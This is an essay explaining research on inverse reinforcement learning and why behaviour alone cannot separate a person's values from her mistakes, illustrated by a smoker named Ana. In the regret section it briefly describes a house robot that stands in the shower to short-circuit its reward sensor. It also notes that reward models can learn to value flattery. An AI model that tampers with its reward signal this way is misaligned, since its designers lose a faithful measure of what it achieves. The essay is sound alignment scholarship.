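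## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from irrationality

The man at the corner shop can predict what Ana will do without working out what she cares about. But an assistant meant to serve her better than she serves herself has to work that out, because copying her choices would also copy her mistakes.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a standard machine learning method for inferring aims from choices. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers supply a reward function, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Writing that function is easy for chess, where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. It is much harder for a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, examples that Rawat and Rust (2026) take from Christiano and colleagues in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning instead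 infers the reward function an agent seems to be pursuing from what the agent does. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, introduced the method and described the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior".

The method can work very well. In what Rawat and Rust believe is its largest published application, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Economists use a similar method called dynamic discrete choice, for example to predict how Danes would buy cars if the tax on new ones fell. Both methods assume that people choose rationally given their beliefs, apart from random disturbances. If many drivers pick the slower road, the researchers infer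 that drivers like something about it, such as the view.

### Rescaled rewards and unseen situations

Inverse reinforcement learning does not give a single answer, even for a perfectly rational agent. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) proved that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change what a rational agent does in any environment. An agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states acts just like one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They compare this to the choice between counting in dollars and in cents.

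A reward function could also give everything the same score. Anything an agent does is optimal under such a function, so no experiment can show that the agent doesn't have it. Amin and Singh set this case aside by requiring a method to succeed only with agents whose rewards are not all the same.

An observer who has seen too little faces a more serious ambiguity. If Ana's assistant has watched her only on evenings when the shop was open and cigarettes were cheap, it can't tell whether she likes smoking a little or a lot. Amin and Singh showed that experiments can remove this ambiguity for a rational agent. If the observer can choose how actions lead from one state to another, and can see the agent's whole policy in each experiment, a small number of experiments is enough to recover the reward function, up to rescaling.

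More observations from a single environment don't achieve the same result. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem about agents who choose better actions more often, according to an exact rule that the observer knows. The rewards can be adjusted so that, in any given situation, the long-run value of every available action changes by the same amount. That amount can be any number and can differ between situations. The agent's choices stay the same because the differences in value between its options haven't changed, so even unlimited data from one environment cannot rule out any of these adjustments.

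In all of these cases the observer already knows how the agent gets from its rewards to its actions, but in Ana's case that is the point in dispute.

### When the planner is unknown

Many methods allow for mistakes by assuming that people are noisily rational. A noisily rational person is more likely to take an action the more it is worth to her, but sometimes slips at random. This is a poor model of Ana. Suppose she would rather not smoke. However slight her preference, the model gives her less than an even chance of smoking on any given evening, and so less than a one-in-a-billion chance of smoking thirty evenings in a row. An observer who attributes mistakes to noise will therefore conclude that she likes smoking, and will become more confident each time she smokes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues showing that systematic mistakes can cause this kind of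 error.

Mistakes can also fade with practice. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who watches someone while she is still learning what to do. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring her preferences and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. But they too need an assumption about the planner, for instance that the learner's choices approach noisy rationality over time.

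Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer can infer without assuming anything about the planner, but they let the observer know everything else about the person's behaviour and surroundings. It knows how her environment works and knows her complete policy, so it would learn nothing from watching her longer. Real observers know less. The 2025 paper *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* examines how behaviour also only partly determines what an agent believes about how the world works.

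Let p be a planner, R a reward function and π a policy. The planner and reward function are compatible with the policy, and so form a decomposition of it, if p(R) = π. Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is to choose the planner that turns every reward function, including R, into π.

The theorem also applies in the other direction. For any planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so.

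The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, but the theorem covers every reward function. Ana's behaviour therefore fits the three readings of her and also one on which she wants above all to annoy her dentist, because some planner would turn that wish into exactly what she does.

### Four policies and eighty-one reward functions

A small example shows how little the observer learns. Suppose Ana's life has only two situations, morning and evening. In each she can smoke or refrain, and her choice never affects what happens next. She then has 2 × 2 = 4 possible policies. Her policy is to refrain in the morning and smoke in the evening.

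A reward function has to score four things: smoking in the morning, refraining in the morning, smoking in the evening and refraining in the evening. If each score is −1, 0 or 1, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible reward functions.

A planner assigns one of the 4 policies to each of the 81 reward functions, so there are 4⁸¹ planners, or about 6 × 10⁴⁸. One of the reward functions gives −1 to smoking and 1 to refraining at both times of day. To be compatible with Ana's behaviour, a planner paired with this reward function must assign her actual policy to it, but can assign any policy to each of the other 80. That leaves 4⁸⁰ planners, exactly a quarter of the total. The count is the same for every reward function.

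Suppose an observer starts out 70 per cent sure that Ana has one of the reward functions on which evening smoking scores −1, and considers all planners equally likely, whatever she values. The policy he sees then had a one in four chance of appearing whether or not he is right about her values. By Bayes' rule, his new probability is (0.7 × 1/4) ÷ (0.7 × 1/4 + 0.3 × 1/4), which is still 0.7. He has therefore learned nothing about what Ana wants, even though he now knows what she will do at every moment.

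He would have learned a good deal if he had known the planner. If Ana always takes an action with the highest score, only 36 of the 81 reward functions remain. Her policy is better than every alternative on only 9 of those, and on the other 27 she is indifferent at least once a day.

Treating all planners as equally likely is admittedly odd, because nearly all of the 4⁸¹ are arbitrary lookup tables under which Ana's conduct has no sensible relation to her values. An observer who gave more weight to planners that serve their owner fairly well would learn something from watching her, but he would have to start with that assumption.

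### How badly an assistant can do

The regret of a course of action is how much less reward it earns than the best course available. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved a lower limit on regret for robots whose reward signal may be faulty. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. If any fault is possible, the robot can't tell whether the false reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for, say, baking cakes.

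The proof pairs every hypothesis about the human's true reward with another in which the reward is reversed and the human is irrational in a different way, so that both predict the same behaviour. The robot can't tell the two apart by observation, and whatever it gains under one it loses under the other. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least half the largest regret that any course of action could incur.

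Armstrong and Mindermann apply this limit to an assistant that does not know a person's planner. They treat her behaviour as a distorted signal of her reward function. Suppose the assistant does Ana's shopping for ten nights, earning a point each night it does what she values and losing one each night it does the opposite. The best total is 10 and the worst is −10, so the largest possible regret is 20. If it buys cigarettes on k nights, its regret is 20 − 2k if she values cigarettes and 2k if she values her health. These add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more. Buying cigarettes every other night keeps the assistant's regret at 10 in either case, while buying them every night risks a regret of 20.

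The limit applies only to the worst case. An assistant with any reason to think one hypothesis more likely than its mirror image could do better on average. Everitt and colleagues did not find their theorem surprising, because if every fault is possible, nothing connects the signal with the truth. One of Armstrong and Mindermann's reviewers for NIPS 2018, a machine learning conference, similarly thought that this part of their paper added little to the earlier theorem, and advised them in a published review to emphasise their result about simplicity more.

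### An agent with three buttons

Perhaps the trouble is that an observer who sees only behaviour misses the mechanism behind it. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier essay by Armstrong, describes an agent called H that has no hidden mechanism, because its entire program is given. H can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1), and an outsider controls a third, X. H begins by pressing B(0) every turn. If the outsider presses X, H switches to B(1), and if he presses X again, H switches back. After many turns, H shuts off.

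Suppose H runs for ten turns and the outsider presses X after the sixth, so that H presses B(0) six times and then B(1) four times. If H values pressing B(0), then pressing X was something like coercive brain surgery, and H lost four points. If H values pressing B(1), then pressing X released it from a tiresome social obligation, and the outsider should have done so sooner. H may also value B(0) until someone presses X and B(1) afterwards. Then pressing X only changed what H enjoys, and H scored ten out of ten, as it would have without X. So someone who wants to do right by H should never press X, should press it at once, or needn't care, depending on which reward function they assign to H.

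Readers of the essay objected that H is nothing like a person. One thought that even a thermostat is more complex, and another asked what values a retractable pen has. Armstrong replied that many human values we haven't examined much are like H and its buttons, because random considerations sway them and we are not sure which considerations matter. That is true of some values, but one could still agree with these readers that people have something H lacks. H shows that we can know an agent's whole program and still not know which values to assign to it, but this doesn't prove that the same is true of Ana.

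The example has an everyday counterpart in advertising. A program shows people manipulative adverts, records their purchases, and infers that they like the product. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a complete policy includes what people do when someone manipulates them. Every purchase could mean either that the advert changed the tastes of rational buyers or that it overrode their judgement and left their tastes unchanged.

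### Why simplicity does not help

Theorem 1 resembles the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that no learning method does well on every problem unless it makes strong assumptions. Learners can usually get around this because real problems have structure, which a preference for simple hypotheses can exploit. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), this preference, known as Occam's razor, is enough for learning when the data are fairly simple. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor does not rule out a planner that turns everything into Ana's policy, even though such a planner sounds contrived.

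They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. A diary that repeats "refrained, smoked" a thousand times has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A record of a thousand coin tosses almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record can print it.

Three contrived accounts of Ana are very simple by this measure. In the first, she wants nothing and acts anyway. Her reward function is zero everywhere, and her planner, p_π, ignores its input and outputs her policy. In the second, she wants only to do whatever she in fact does. The reward function R_π gives 1 to the action her policy prescribes and 0 to any other, and the "greedy" planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In the third, she loathes everything she does and always does what she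 loathes most. Her planner is then −p_g and her reward function is −R_π. All three are degenerate decompositions, meaning that they fit her policy perfectly but give no sensible description of her values.

For any planner p, the planner −p does with each reward function what p would do with the opposite one, so −p(R) = p(−R). This means −p(−R) = p(R), so if a planner and a reward function fit Ana's behaviour π, their negatives fit it too. The table applies this to the weak-willed reading of Ana as well as to the greedy pair. Each cell gives the score for refraining, then the score for smoking.

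| Decomposition | Morning scores | Evening scores | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants nothing: (p_π, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Ignores the scores and outputs her policy |
| Wants to do what she does: (p_g, R_π) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the highest score |
| Loathes what she does: (−p_g, −R_π) | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Takes the lowest score |
| Weak-willed: (p, R) | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | Takes the highest score in the morning; smokes in the evening regardless |
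| Weak-willed, reversed: (−p, −R) | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | Takes the lowest score in the morning; smokes in the evening regardless |

In every row, Ana refrains from smoking in the morning and smokes in the evening. In the reversed account, she wants to ruin her lungs. She irrationally holds back each morning, and her craving leads her to act on her goal each evening. An assistant that accepted this account and tried to pursue her goal more efficiently than she does would bring her cigarettes in the morning too.

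These decompositions are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. Applying any compatible pair's planner to its reward function yields Ana's policy, so a program for the pair needs only a short addition to become a program for the policy. The pair therefore can't be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs are not much more complex than the policy, because building them from it takes only a step or two. For example, one of them combines a reward function of zero with a planner that ignores its input and always returns the policy.

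Armstrong and Mindermann turn this into a condition on programming languages. They call a language c-reasonable if converting a pair into one of the three degenerate pairs, or reversing its signs, never lengthens the shortest program by more than c bits. Suppose c is 500, and the simplest pair compatible with Ana's policy takes a million bits. Each degenerate pair then has a program of at most 1,000,500 bits, so the degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs, which is Proposition 7. Proposition 8 states that any compatible pair and its sign-reversed version have comparable complexity. Reversing the signs twice restores the original, so neither pair's shortest program can be more than c bits longer than the other's.

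A similar symmetry applies to probabilities. Suppose an observer thinks that Ana's planner is independent of her values, and considers each planner exactly as likely as its negative. Then watching Ana will never change the odds he gives to a reward function against its opposite, whatever his other probabilities are.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

Propositions 7 and 8 leave open how much a difference of c matters. On the usual formal version of Occam's razor, every extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, so one that is ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less likely. If the sensible decomposition of Ana were the simplest, a degenerate rival fifty bits longer would have a negligible probability. Armstrong and Mindermann give no number for c and require only that it feel "intuitively low enough". One NIPS reviewer made a related complaint about the draft,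 which put the degenerate pairs in a set of simplest pairs whose size grows exponentially with the draft's constant.

The propositions therefore show that simplicity cannot count heavily against the degenerate pairs unless c is large. To show that simplicity favours them, Armstrong and Mindermann must also claim that a sensible decomposition is considerably more complex than these pairs. They state this as Conjecture 9 and describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative. By "sensible" they mean compatible with human judgements about rationality. They don't define this formally, because a formal definition would probably already solve the problem.

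They argue that human irrationality is full of detail. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they were willing to pay for goods. A complete decomposition must do more than label this anchoring bias. It must also specify how strong the effect is in a particular person and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. In effect, the decomposition records how far Ana falls short, in every situation, of the best she could do by her own standards. The degenerate pairs contain almost none of this detail. Under two of them she never falls short, and under the third she falls short by the same amount every time.

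But Ana's policy is complicated too, and the degenerate pairs contain all of it. The question is whether a sensible decomposition needs information that the policy does not contain. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does, because people judge rationality differently. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Another study found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can affect how people assess their own values. A decomposition of Ana would therefore contain information about the culture and personality of whoever produced it. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

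These arguments are not equally strong. If judges disagree, specifying one judge's answer takes extra information, but it may not take much. Choosing one decomposition from a thousand takes only ten bits. The long failure to find a simple theory is also weak evidence, since nobody has searched for one by trying programs in order of length. The case therefore rests mostly on the map of Ana's biases. If the shortest program for her behaviour happens to generate it from her values and biases, including the map adds almost nothing to the program's length. Conjecture 9 is in effect a guess that the program doesn't work that way. The draft stated this claim as a formal assumption. The same NIPS reviewer first called it strong and unjustified, but found it convincing after reading the authors' explanation.

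The same construction works in physics. Instead of laws that act on an initial state, a theory could have an empty initial state and a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens. This theory need be only slightly longer than the best one, because the best one can be used to generate the list. Hardly anyone would give up on simplicity in physics for that reason, so showing that degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as possible can't be enough to reject simplicity here. But physicists mostly want predictions, and either theory provides them. Ana's assistant can already predict everything she does. It still needs to know how to separate her values from her irrationality, which her behaviour leaves open.

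### The choice of language

The length of a program depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible decomposition and every other pair takes an enormous program. Occam's razor would then give the right answer, but only because the language was designed to produce it. Their condition excludes such a language unless c is enormous, because reversing the signs would turn a one-character program into an enormous one. Any two languages assign complexities that differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and which languages are reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

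A less contrived language would cause more difficulty. Imagine one with built-in commands for craving, lapse, promise and remorse, as well as the usual loops and minus signs. A programmer could write the weak-willed reading of Ana in a few lines, and perhaps no shorter program would reproduce her behaviour. The conversions would still be short, so Propositions 7 and 8 would hold, but Conjecture 9 would be false. However, whoever chose this language would have built an understanding of people into it, and Armstrong and Mindermann could fairly call that a normative assumption. Lewis's presumption against gerrymandered contents similarly favours some descriptions of a person over others before any evidence comes in.

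Other measures of complexity do not obviously help. Counting running time as well as length seems to penalise the greedy planner, which has to consult Ana's policy once for every action open to her to find the highest score. But Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a way to avoid most of this delay if the planner can read the program that computes the reward function. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help either, because a reward function of zero is as simple as possible and the greedy planner is nearly as simple. Requiring both components to be about equally complex would exclude all three standard cases, but one could get round this rule by treating Ana as wanting nothing in the mornings and as greedy in the evenings.

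Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who introduced a later reposting of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He said it does not clearly extend to all the ways machine learning penalises complicated answers, although he thought it suggested that these would fail too.

### Hume's gap

Armstrong and Mindermann regard their No Free Lunch result as an instance of a problem David Hume raised in the eighteenth century, that premises about what is the case never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. In their version, Ana's behaviour is the "is" and her reward function is the "ought". *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies Hume's point to every method that learns values from data. Someone who ranks one option above another may be expressing a deep commitment, a passing whim or a wish to fit in. They may also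 have misunderstood the options, or be trying to influence what the AI does later. The paper treats even the assumption that people have a utility function, which the data could be used to estimate, as a normative commitment.

The comparison with Hume's is-ought problem is not quite right, because the gap in Theorem 1 comes earlier, between what Ana does and what she wants. A realist about goals will think that both are matters of fact. "Ana wants to stop smoking" is a statement about Ana, and it does not say what anyone ought to do. Hume's problem arises at the next step, because even if the assistant established that the statement was true, it wouldn't follow that the assistant ought to leave out the cigarettes. Armstrong and Mindermann also express their point in terms of probability. To work out how likely Ana's policy is given her reward function, an observer has to average over planners,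 which requires a prior over them. He lacks that prior, a common problem in science that is not specific to morality.

Still, dividing a person into a planner and a reward function is partly normative. If we blame Ana's planner for the evening cigarette, we are calling the cigarette a mistake and saying that she should have done otherwise by her own standards. Mapping her biases requires a standard for what counts as a mistake. On Williams's version of interpretivism, the connection is even closer, because what counts as a good reason helps determine what she wants. An interpretivist of his kind could accept the comparison with Hume almost as it stands, whereas a realist should treat it as an analogy.

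## Which assumptions and further evidence narrow the choice

An assistant that shops for Ana needs more than her behaviour to separate her values from her mistakes. Most methods add a planner, which is an assumption about how Ana gets from her reward function to her actions. With that assumption, the assistant can work backwards from her actions to her reward function.

### Noisy rationality

The usual choice is a noisily rational planner, which has a standard formula. Let Q(s, a) be the long-run value to Ana of taking action a in situation s, including whatever she can expect afterwards. The probability that she takes action a is then

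P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) ÷ Σ exp(βQ(s, b)),

where the sum runs over every action b open to her. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at very high β she almost never slips.

Suppose smoking tonight is worth 1 more to Ana than refraining. She smokes with a probability of 73 per cent if β = 1, and 95 per cent if β = 3. An observer can also work from her choices back to her values. If Ana smoked on 27 of 30 evenings, her odds of smoking would be 9 to 1, so β times the difference in value would be the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. The observer can't work out β and the difference separately, but if he assumes that β is positive, he can conclude that smoking is worth more to her. This further assumption rules out the opposite account, on which she does what she dislikes.

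Economists derive the same formula from different assumptions. In dynamic discrete choice, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person makes no mistakes, but she knows things the researcher doesn't, such as how stressful her day was. These change the values of her options from one evening to the next. If the changes follow what statisticians call an extreme value distribution, her choices look random to the researcher and have the same probabilities as before. Ana's three evenings without a cigarette could therefore be mistakes or what she wanted. Whether an assistant that made sure she smoked every night would be correcting her errors or overriding her decisions depends on which account is right.

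Developers of language models also rely on noisy rationality. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and commonly fit a reward function by assuming that the formula gives the probability of each choice. If 73 per cent of choices favour one answer, its fitted reward is 1 point higher than the other's (with β = 1). If people picked it because it was longer or flattered them, the fitted reward function includes length or flattery as something they value.

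Noise in a judge's choices can make them more informative. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited data of different kinds would reveal about a reward function. If a noisy judge compared every possible stretch of behaviour with every other, her choices would determine the whole reward function, apart from rewards for things that can't happen. If she never made a mistake, her choices would show only the order of the options.

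Suppose Ana always ranks quitting above cutting down, and cutting down above carrying on. Her scores could be 10, 9 and 0, or 10, 1 and 0. If half of all attempts to quit end in carrying on, an attempt is worth 5, so cutting down is the better plan under the first set of scores but not the second. If Ana's choices were noisy, meaning she sometimes chose by mistake, they would reveal which set is hers, because she would often confuse two options that are close in value. But Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

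### What a known planner leaves open

Even if the planner is known and noisy, choices in one environment leave much of the reward function undetermined. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) counts how much. With n situations and k actions in each, a reward function has n × k numbers. The probabilities of the actions in each situation must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, and n remain free. For Ana's mornings and evenings, with two possible actions in each, the reward function has four numbers and her behaviour supplies two.

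The numbers are free because choices alone don't separate what someone enjoys now from what she expects to enjoy later. Ana can stop on her way home at a café where her friends smoke. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to her and her friends' company later is worth 2, but she discounts anything later to 40 per cent of its value. Stopping is worth 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8 more to her than going straight home, and with β = 1 her odds of stopping are about 6 to 1. The odds would be the same if the coffee were worth 1.8 and the company nothing.

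A more patient person with the same tastes, who discounts later things only to 90 per cent, would stop with odds of about 16 to 1, because 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The two sets of odds give two equations with one solution. Cao and colleagues proved more generally that observing the same reward function at two discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments, usually determines it up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies two experts who share a reward function but act in different environments, and also finds that some ambiguity about the reward function can never be removed by watching experts.

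The added constant is harmless, but the assumption that the reward function stays the same is more doubtful. Two people rarely have identical tastes, and Ana's tastes may change when she moves from the city to her sister's village. If she behaves differently there, someone has to decide whether the cause is her new surroundings or a change in what she values.

What the assistant will do with the answer also matters. Skalse and colleagues show that most of the remaining ambiguity does no harm if the assistant only has to find the best policy in the environment where it learned the reward. The ambiguity can do great harm in other environments if rewards depend on what happens after an action. Suppose that when Ana smokes on the balcony, her sister notices half the time. On one account, being noticed is worth −10 and going unnoticed is worth 12. On another, being noticed is worth 2 and going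 unnoticed is worth 0. A cigarette is worth 1 on average on both accounts, so Ana behaves the same. If the assistant now buys an air freshener that cuts the chance of being noticed to 10 per cent, a cigarette is worth 9.8 on the first account and 0.2 on the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that when the effects of actions change in this way, the old data may put no limit on the average reward an observer infers. An assistant is meant to change Ana's circumstances, so it will often face this problem.

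### When the assumed planner is wrong

All these results assume that the observer has the right planner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that the observer ever will, except perhaps in very narrow domains. They point out that a complete account of how human preferences produce human behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

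Some errors about a person's planner are harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the same two researchers count an inferred reward function as good enough if, for example, it ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. By their central lemma, if an assumed planner meets this standard when it is correct, using it for someone with a different planner is safe exactly when her real planner treats each reward function as the assumed planner would treat a harmlessly altered version of it. A mistake about β passes this test because someone with twice the assumed β acts like someone with the assumed β and doubled rewards, and doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking.

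A mistake about weakness of will doesn't go away. Many psychologists describe people as hyperbolic discounters, who divide the value of a reward by 1 plus a multiple of the delay. Suppose an evening cigarette is worth 4 to Ana, waking up without a cough is worth 7, and she divides each value by 1 plus the delay in half-days. At nine in the morning, the cigarette is one half-day away and waking up without a cough is two, so they are worth 4/2 = 2 and 7/3 = 2.33, and she resolves not to smoke. At nine in the evening they are worth 4 and 7/2 = 3.5, and she smokes. Someone who discounted by a fixed percentage per half-day could not reverse her preference like this, because waiting would change both values in the same proportion. An observer who assumed that Ana hardly discounts overnight would conclude from her evenings that she values the cigarette more than waking up without a cough.

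How large such errors can get depends on how one measures them. Numerical distance between two reward functions is a poor guide, because scores of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same action are close but lead to opposite conduct, while scores of 1 and 100 may lead to the same conduct. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate remove differences that don't affect how policies rank, then rescale the reward functions before comparing them. Their distance is 0 for reward functions that rank policies identically and 1 for exact opposites. They conclude that a very mild error about the planner can lead to a very large error about the reward.

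That result shows only what can happen, and an observer may do better. In experiments that Skalse and Abate cite, Chan and colleagues (2021) tried many models of irrationality from psychology. The wrong model could produce large errors, but the errors shrank as the model improved. This gives some reason to keep working on better planners.

### Learning the biases

Owain Evans and colleagues took this approach in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). They simulated people walking to restaurants who had false beliefs about what was open or discounted the future hyperbolically. One walker heads for a vegetarian café but gives in to a doughnut shop on the way, while another foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. The researchers' program allowed for such planners as well as rational ones, and inferred preferences and biases together. Volunteers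 shown the same choices also explained them by ignorance and temptation.

If Ana crossed the road every evening to avoid the corner shop, that would be good evidence for the weak-willed reading, given a planner that allows for temptation. A perfectly rational walker would have no reason to make the detour. But the program could find only the biases its designers had thought of. They also chose to put discounting in the planner, though one could instead put it in the reward function and say that Ana simply cares more about tonight than about tomorrow.

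In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases instead of listing them by hand. They trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated people with various biases. Behaviour alone can't determine both the planner and the rewards, so one version assumed that the true rewards were known for some tasks, and the other assumed that people were close to rational. Learning the planner could work better than assuming a wrong one, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

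Researchers can get around the theorem about planners and rewards, sometimes easily, if they know the rewards in some tasks. They could pay Ana for points in a computer game, see how she plans, and use that model of her planning to interpret what she does in the evenings. They would have to assume that she cares about the points and that she plans the same way when she gives in to a craving as when she plays a game.

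### Testing Ana

Other researchers have looked for better data. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether an AI can tell a biased user from an unbiased one. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail at unknown rates, and the AI sees only the choices. Suppose Ana relaxes each evening with either a cigarette or a walk. Before choosing, she randomly draws a guess at each option's success rate from her current beliefs, then takes the option with the higher guess. Afterward, she updates her beliefs based on how relaxed she thinks she is.

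If she mistakes a fixed proportion of successes for failures and failures for successes, the AI cannot detect this from her choices, however many it observes. Suppose cigarettes really relax her on 40 per cent of evenings and walks on 60 per cent, but she mistakes half of all failures for successes. She then perceives success rates of 70 and 80 per cent, and chooses exactly as an unbiased person would if those were the true rates. Walks still look better to her, but a person who mistook every success for a failure and every failure for a success would perceive 60 per cent for cigarettes and 40 per cent for walks. The AI therefore could not tell from her choices alone whether walks are really better for her.

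Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what a person already believes. The surer Ana is that cigarettes relax her, the less likely she is to notice when one doesn't. Biechy and colleagues proved that, for certain starting beliefs, a person with this bias has some chance of choosing a worse option forever. They leave open whether watching alone could expose the bias, but an experiment can. The AI arranges for Ana's cigarettes to fail to relax her many evenings in a row. If she is unbiased, she learns from this and goes for a walk instead, but if she is biased, she doesn't notice and smokes again.

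The guarantee requires Ana to be very confident. Suppose the chance that she notices a failure is at most the square of her remaining doubt, and the AI's target error rate is at most 10 per cent. The theorem then applies if she is about as confident as someone who began with an open mind and has since perceived 59 successes and no failures. The test might still work if Ana is less confident, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

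The experiment also assumes that Ana smokes in order to relax. If she likes smoking for its own sake, she will continue however often it fails to relax her, and the AI will wrongly conclude that she is biased. The test can distinguish two accounts of her beliefs because her goal is already fixed in the model. Few people would welcome an assistant that spoils their evenings to learn about them, though Biechy and colleagues also describe a gentler version that never overrides the user's choices.

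### Learners and imperfect examples

An observer can instead watch someone learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare two kinds of learner. One has vanishing regret, meaning her average shortfall from the best option tends to zero. An observer can do almost as well as she does by predicting that her latest choice is best. But however long he watches, he can't in general work out how much better it is than the alternatives. If Ana tries several flavors of nicotine gum and settles on mint, he learns that she likes mint best, but not how much more she likes it than cherry.

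The other learner's choices approach noisy rationality, so she still buys cherry now and then. If she ends up buying mint four times out of five and cherry the rest, the formula with β = 1 puts mint's reward above cherry's by ln 4, or about 1.4. For this learner, the researchers prove that matching the frequencies of past choices recovers the rewards increasingly well, once their total is fixed. They conjecture a guarantee for a different measure, which compares the choice probabilities that the inferred and true rewards would produce.

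Both results fit gum better than cigarettes. They assume that a person comes to act on her values with practice, and Ana has been practising for years.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes a limit on how far people go wrong, but nothing about the kinds of mistakes they make. For each person observed, someone sets an upper limit ε on how much reward that person forgoes. The method keeps only the reward functions under which everyone observed stays within their limit.

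Suppose there are two actions, smoking and refraining, with scores that are never negative and add up to 1. Ana always smokes. If she is perfectly rational (ε = 0), refraining scores at most 0.5. If she may fall short by up to 0.2 (ε = 0.2), refraining can score up to 0.6. Now add a cousin who shares her values, never smokes, and is perfectly rational. Refraining must then score at least 0.5, so the range is 0.5 to 0.6. Adding people never widens the range, and Kim and colleagues show that a new person is sure to narrow it if he does enough that nobody else did and his ε is low enough. They also prove that people with different shortcomings can together identify the right rewards, even if none of them behaves nearly optimally.

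The result depends on the declared limits. If refraining is worth 0.9 to Ana and smoking 0.1, she falls short by 0.8 when she smokes, and a declared limit of 0.2 would rule out her true reward function. Kim and colleagues therefore have to assume that no limit is too strict. But anyone who could say how far Ana falls short of her own standards would already know a good deal about those standards. The range above also still includes the reward function that scores both actions equally, which doesn't help an assistant, so Kim and colleagues need additional rules for choosing among the remaining reward functions.

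*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) discusses such rules. One could pick any surviving reward function, guard against the worst of them, or take an average. An average requires weights, and equal weights on reward functions can still favour some behaviour over others. Suppose one street leads to a single further option and another leads to two. If every score is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, the second street will be the better choice more than half the time, because a person there can take the better of two options. An observer who weights Ana's possible values equally will therefore think she is more likely to take the second street. Lazzati and Metelli instead propose weights that treat possible policies evenly, which is a reasonable convention but not one that Ana's behaviour requires.

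### Effective planners and simple rewards

The degenerate decompositions look absurd partly because their planners are useless. An observer could give more weight to planners that would serve a person well whatever she wanted. In the small example where Ana's life consists of a morning and an evening, the observer could measure this by averaging each planner's reward over all 81 reward functions.

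| Planner | Average total score |
|---|---|
| Takes the higher score both times | 0.89 |
| Takes the higher score in the morning, smokes in the evening regardless | 0.44 |
| Ignores the scores and always follows Ana's policy | 0 |
| Takes the lower score both times | −0.89 |

This rules out the readings on which Ana wants nothing or hates everything she does. But it favours reading her as perfectly rational over reading her as weak-willed, and it doesn't count against the reading on which she wants only to do whatever she does.

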